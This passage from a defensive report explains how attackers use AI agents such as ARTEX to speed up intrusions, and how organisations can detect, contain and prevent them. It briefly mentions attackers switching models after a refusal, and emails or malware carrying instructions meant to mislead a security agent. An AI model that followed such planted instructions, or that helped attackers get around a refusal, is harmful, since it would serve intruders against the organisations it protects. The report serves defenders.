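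However, the article also repeats Iozzo's description of LAMEHUG as malware that could make decisions in real time during lateral movement, but the attack CERT-UA described used only fixed prompts for routine commands. Both outside experts in the article run companies that sell security products, and neither questions Microsoft's findings.

Coverage again varied in tone in October, when Microsoft published its 2026 annual report. Infosecurity Magazine reported that AI "cuts post-compromise attack time to minutes". In the report's opening statement, Microsoft wrote that AI had compressed "the security cycle from days to minutes", a looser claim that follows a passage about both attackers and defenders. The headline of Geller (2026), *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, focused on what companies should do.

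## What should defenders change?

Attackers who use AI mostly do familiar things faster, so defenders can keep most of their methods but have to apply them sooner and leave fewer gaps. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reached a similar conclusion after responding to many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. Its 1 December alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), says that tools such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI let attackers go after more organisations and try more ways into each one, but don't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit.

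### Watching behaviour

Attackers can now rewrite malware easily and may discard a web address within days, so lists of known files and addresses go out of date faster. These lists still stop careless attackers and take little effort to use, but defenders also need protection that works against files nobody has seen before.

Behavioural detection uses records of events, such as a program starting, opening a file or connecting to another machine. Security software on a computer keeps these records, and sign-in systems and cloud services keep similar ones. Detection software compares the events with rules that describe known attack methods, or with what is normal for that person or machine. One event rarely proves an attack, since an accountant's spreadsheet program might start a command tool for a legitimate reason. If the tool then reads the browser's saved passwords and contacts a server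 that no one at the company has used before, an innocent explanation is much less likely. Malware rewritten in another programming language would produce the same sequence of events.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends this approach, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's Mandiant in 2025. Signs to look for include unusual access to routers and similar devices at the edge of a network, and sudden bulk requests to a cloud service. In its March advice on phishing, Microsoft tells defenders to judge a message by how it arrived and whether it makes sense in context, not only by its language. Employees who learned to recognise phishing by its bad grammar need new training.

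The main drawback is false alarms. If a company's computers start a million programs a day and a detection rule wrongly flags one start in 10,000, the company gets 100 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours, more than two people can do in a working day.

The company could wait for a second sign, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server, before raising an alarm. If one in 100 of the harmless cases has the second sign, false alarms fall to one a day. But if only 80 of every 100 real attacks have it, the company misses the other 20. False alarms may also fall by less, because one harmless activity can cause both signs. For example, an administrator who installs new software on every computer starts unusual programs and contacts new servers at the same time.

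### How much time defenders have

CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move laterally to another system after first gaining access, a period it calls breakout time. It described this as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

Mandiant instead measured the time between one group breaking into a network and handing its access to a second group, which carries out the ransomware attack or other serious damage. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group, which specialises in break-ins, now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection, which an ordinary script can do without AI.

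| What was measured | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to lateral movement, average | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike, criminal intrusions in 2025 |
| Entry to lateral movement, fastest case | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike, criminal intrusions in 2025 |
| Entry to hand-off to a second group, median | 22 seconds | Mandiant, 2025 cases |
| Entry to discovery, median | 14 days | Mandiant, 2025 cases |
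| Entry to discovery, median for spies and for North Korean IT workers | 122 days each | Mandiant, 2025 cases |

All these figures come from companies that sell security services and describe the intrusions those companies saw. They also predate ARTEX. CrowdStrike credits AI with the shorter breakout time but doesn't compare intrusions with and without AI. Kutscher is more cautious and says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

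CrowdStrike's later threat hunting report, which covers the 12 months to June 2026, describes one intruder who went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that this edition counts automated attacks for the first time, so its totals may not be directly comparable with those of earlier years.

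A team that takes half an hour to examine an alarm and another half hour to get permission to disconnect a machine will usually be too late to confine an intruder to one computer. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) therefore advises organisations to automate the first response, so that software cancels stolen credentials and isolates affected machines at once and people review the case afterwards. CISA asks organisations to name people who may carry out containment steps that managers have approved and staff have tested in advance. This removes the wait for permission, but someone must still be available to act.

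When containment is automatic, each false alarm interrupts someone's work. Suppose an intrusion that spreads would cost a company $500,000 and isolating a laptop by mistake costs $100. If isolation reliably stops the intruder, it saves the company money when more than one alarm in 5,000 is real. Mistakenly isolating the server that runs its online shop might cost $50,000, so more than one alarm in ten would have to be real. The company can therefore let software isolate laptops and individual accounts on fairly weak evidence, and have a person decide whether to isolate the shop's server.

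Because the hand-offs are quick, Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as warnings that a second, more dangerous group is about to arrive. Security teams often leave these alerts until later. Responding sooner adds work, and a team with too many false alarms won't be able to do it.

Defenders need a different response to slow intruders. The median time to discovery rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, even as criminals moved faster, and Kutscher thinks a likely reason is that attackers are getting better at avoiding detection. Many companies keep activity records for 90 days. The median for spies and North Korean IT workers was 122 days, so in at least half of those cases, a company with 90-day records could no longer see how the intrusion began.

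### Old weaknesses at a higher speed

The UK's NCSC titled its November guidance on these attacks *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but no new weaknesses. The FBI's 13 November list of openings that ARTEX users exploited includes weak administrator passwords, passwords written into a website's code and services that required no sign-in. A company can close all of these without special defences against AI.

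Many of the weaknesses were on systems that companies had half forgotten, such as supplier portals, old applications and the servers behind a mobile app. A human intruder with limited time would probably start with the main website, but an AI agent can try every system. The FBI therefore recommends a full inventory of systems that can be reached from the internet.

It also recommends changing the order in which companies fix flaws. They often start with those that have the highest severity scores, but AI agents quickly combine several minor mistakes into a route to administrator access. A moderate flaw in a supplier portal may matter more than a severe one on an isolated test machine if the portal's server can read the customer database.

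Defenders also need to install security updates (patches) faster. Of the attacks CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 on flaws with published demonstration code, 88% came within 48 hours of the code's release, SecurityBrief UK reports. A company that installs updates once a month waits about 15 days on average, which is far too long for a system that anyone on the internet can reach.

Installing patches immediately wouldn't prevent every attack. CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before their public disclosure, and Mandiant estimated that exploitation began on average seven days before a patch existed. A company can protect itself against some unknown flaws by taking unnecessary systems off the internet, and limit the damage from others by dividing its network into separate parts. Companies may also have more patches to install. Ollie Whitehouse, the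 NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI helps people find flaws that had been in software for years, according to The Record.

CISA recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. When the second factor is an ordinary code, a victim can type both the password and the code into a fake page, and the attacker can use them immediately. A passkey or security key works only at the genuine site's address, so a fake page can't capture anything usable. However, the device-code attacks that Microsoft described in April send victims to the genuine sign-in page, so this check doesn't stop them. A company that doesn't need device-code sign-in should switch it off. Attackers also bypass sign-in altogether by stealing the tokens that keep people signed in.

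Programs also have credentials, which often last for years. The FBI advises replacing permanent ones with short-lived tokens that permit only a particular task. If a programmer accidentally publishes a token that expires after an hour, someone who finds it the next day can't use it. An agent that finds it within seconds still can, so narrow permissions matter as much as a short life. If the published key is permanent, the company has to cancel it and issue a new one, because someone may have copied it before it was deleted from the code.

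There is some evidence that ordinary defences work against agents. The FBI describes attackers using ARTEX to try several well-known methods of reaching domain controllers, but endpoint protection, the security software on the machines, blocked these attempts. The agents also searched for Windows computers that lacked a particular security product. So if a company protects 95% of its computers, an agent may quickly find the other 5%.

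### How to notice an agent

Agents correct their mistakes faster than people can, and ordinary scripts don't correct them at all. Microsoft based its ARTEX guidance of 25 November on this difference. Its "most reliable and durable signal", as quoted by Greig, is a wide variety of requests in a short time, followed by variations on the same technique or a next step at machine speed. The FBI's signs also include using newly found credentials and creating accounts within seconds. Inside a network, agents may read far more than any employee would need. The FBI reports that ARTEX users listed more than 110,000 entries in an organisation's directory of users, machines and groups.

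Blocking the attackers' addresses is much less reliable. The FBI published 102 of them in its December notice, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), but it told organisations to investigate each address before blocking it. Attackers often rent servers from cloud companies, which later give the same address to another customer. An address used in an attack in October may belong to a harmless business by December, and the attacker may have moved elsewhere.

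Tool signatures have a similar problem. Programs that contact a website usually send a user agent, a short text that identifies the software. Some ARTEX traffic includes the tool's name in its user agent, and Microsoft found that ARTEX doesn't hide its activity by default. A rule that looks for the name is worth having, but attackers can change the text. The FBI has seen misleading labels with words such as "authorized", which suggest that the traffic is part of an approved security test. Defenders should check such labels against their own schedule of tests.

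Looking for bursts of activity has limits too. In the Azure attack that Microsoft linked to JADEPUFFER, the intruder explored for hours at a pace a person could match before starting rapid deletions. A system that looked only for bursts might have raised its first alarm after the deletions began. Comparing the hijacked account's activity with its normal baseline would have had a better chance of exposing the intruder earlier, because an account that exists to run one program seldom needs to explore a whole cloud environment.

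The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy and likely to trigger alerts, but warns that an attack may reach its goal before defenders can coordinate a response. Stopping an agent in time therefore depends on the automatic containment described above.

### Fraudulent employees as insider risk

When an outsider steals a password, the company can reset it. But Jasper Sleet's workers use accounts that the company created for them, often to do work it asked for, so there may be no malware or break-in to find. In March, Microsoft advised companies to treat these cases as insider risk, a field that usually deals with employees who steal data or sabotage systems. Security teams then look for misuse of legitimate access, including small misuses over a long time.

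The first defence is to screen candidates carefully when hiring. In its 2025 account of the scheme, Microsoft recommends that employers see candidates on camera in several sessions, have them hold identity documents up to the camera, and require notarised proof of identity. It also recommends speaking to referees by phone or video, and checking that a candidate's phone number doesn't appear on other people's profiles. Microsoft considers staffing companies the easiest way for these workers to get into a business, so it advises particular care with the people they supply.

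Any one of these checks can fail. A stolen identity may pass a background check because the person really exists, and the scheme's workers sometimes pay accomplices to stand in for them on video calls. Employers can learn more by comparing the face in the interview with the face on the document and the face that joins meetings three months later. Microsoft advises keeping recordings of interviews, which makes this comparison possible. Microsoft also lists flaws that can reveal an altered video, such as a face that breaks up when a hand passes in front of it, but better software will leave fewer of them.

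Once a company has hired someone, Microsoft recommends that it look for remote-control software that appears as soon as the new employee's laptop arrives, especially together with a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide a user's location. Other signs are sign-ins from an unexpected country, working hours that don't match those of colleagues, and a camera that never works.

Honest employees also travel, use VPNs and have broken cameras. Microsoft says unrelated activity can trigger several of its alerts and that a match with its criteria doesn't prove a worker is North Korean. It doesn't say how often the alerts are wrong. A company should apply the hiring checks to every remote candidate instead of singling out people with foreign names or accents. This is fairer, and it works better because the scheme's workers often pose as locals.

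If a company identifies such a worker, Microsoft recommends that a small, trusted group first find out what the person can access, whether other employees are collaborators or aliases, and whether the identity belongs to a real victim. Closing one account too soon could warn the others. Investigating first conflicts with the advice to contain intruders within minutes, but a reasonable compromise is to let the person's behavior determine how fast to act. The company probably has time to investigate someone who has quietly drawn a salary for four months, but it should cut off access immediately if that person starts copying source code, even if doing so spoils the investigation.

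### What AI companies and platforms can do

Microsoft reported in 2025 that it had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts created by North Korean IT workers. By March 2026, it said it had disrupted thousands of accounts linked to such fraud. To find these workers at its customers' companies, Microsoft uses a machine learning system that combines weak signs, such as impossible travel (sign-ins from places too far apart to travel between in the time available), and picks out the most suspicious accounts. Microsoft's analysts check these accounts before the company warns the customer.

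Closing an email account does little harm by itself, because a new one takes only minutes to open. A public repository that Microsoft found in October 2024 contained suspected workers' accounts on LinkedIn, GitHub, Upwork and other services, along with records of apparent payments to accomplices. If Microsoft shares such a find, each platform can close the accounts it hosts. A professional profile with years of history is much harder to replace than an email address.

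AI companies can also close attackers' accounts and share what they learn, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but only if the attackers use their services. An attacker who runs a model on their own computer has no account to close, and one who uses ARTEX can switch to another company's model after a refusal. Companies that offer the Chinese models these attackers mostly use could close accounts on their online services, if they were willing to look for abuse.

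*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports Amazon's finding that groups linked to China used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to run models that helped them find more keys. Closing the accounts does little to stop this, because each one belongs to a different victim. Customers can reduce the damage by setting spending limits on their keys and cancelling any they no longer use.

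Withdrawing ARTEX from GitHub achieved little, because copies already existed. Platforms that host code can probably do more about leaked credentials. They can search public code for keys, as attackers do, and warn the owner or the company that issued the key.

### Does AI help the defenders?

Defenders also use AI, but there are few published measurements of how well it works. In the summary of its threat hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) puts the rate of "AI agent-triggered detection leads" at 2.5 times that of human-triggered ones. A lead is a sign of possible trouble that someone should investigate. The phrase could mean that CrowdStrike's own agents produce more leads than its human analysts, which would be mildly encouraging, although a count of leads doesn't show how many were real attacks. It could also mean that AI agents on customers' computers set off more leads than human users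 do, in which case companies' own use of AI is making behavioural detection noisier.

Microsoft's system for finding fake workers has contributed to real warnings, but Microsoft hasn't said how many suspects its analysts cleared or how many fake workers the system missed. To judge any such product, a buyer would need both numbers and an estimate of how much sooner it stops an attack than existing staff and tools would.

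The NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from an agent's mistakes. If an attacker's agent crashes a hospital's server, the attacker loses one target, but if the hospital's own agent crashes it, the hospital may have to cancel operations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC and its partners in four other countries have also warned about agents with too much access, and about problems that are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its work. That guidance is for any company that uses agents, but a security agent needs unusually broad access to do its job.

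A security agent also has to read material written by attackers, such as emails and malware, which may contain instructions meant to mislead it. The FBI says internal systems that read untrusted material must not be able to make payments, alter records or change system settings without a person's approval. Applied strictly, this would prevent an AI agent from isolating a computer based on an email it had just read. A company can follow both this rule and the FBI's advice on speed by using fixed, tested rules for containment and AI to summarise the evidence for the person who reviews it.

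Automated testing is a safer first step. The FBI recommends it because occasional tests by people measure only how well a company resists attackers who work at human speed. The company can choose when the test runs and which systems it may touch, and can fix the weaknesses before an attacker finds them. According to FutureScot, defensive agents that detect and contain attacks in real time are still part of the NCSC's vision for the future.

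### What a small organisation should do first

CISA's full list is long for a company with 20 employees and no security staff. The steps below draw on that list, starting with those that address the most common ways attackers get in, then those that address the damage hardest to undo. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, 32% of intrusions began with a software flaw, 11% with a deceptive phone call and 6% with a phishing email. Small companies may see a different mix, since many can't afford a firm like Mandiant and so are less likely to be in its data.

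1. Turn on multifactor authentication for every account, starting with email and administrators, and use passkeys or security keys where the service supports them.
2. List everything the internet can reach, switch off what nobody needs and turn on automatic updates for the rest. Old remote-access services and forgotten websites are good places to look.
3. Keep a backup that the company's normal administrator accounts can't change or delete, and practise restoring it. Ransomware groups now often try to destroy backups.
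4. Close old accounts, cancel unused keys and take administrator rights away from people who don't need them every day.
5. Decide who may disconnect a computer or block an account without asking anyone, and write down how to reach them at night. Staff should also confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by calling a number they already have.

The first four steps don't require anyone to watch for attacks, which matters for a company that can't afford a security team. An office that is open 40 hours a week is empty 76% of the time, and AI agents work at night. A small company that wants someone to respond during those hours will usually have to pay an outside service. Before signing, it should ask what access the service needs and how to revoke it, because attackers reached ConnectWise's customers through a supplier those customers trusted.
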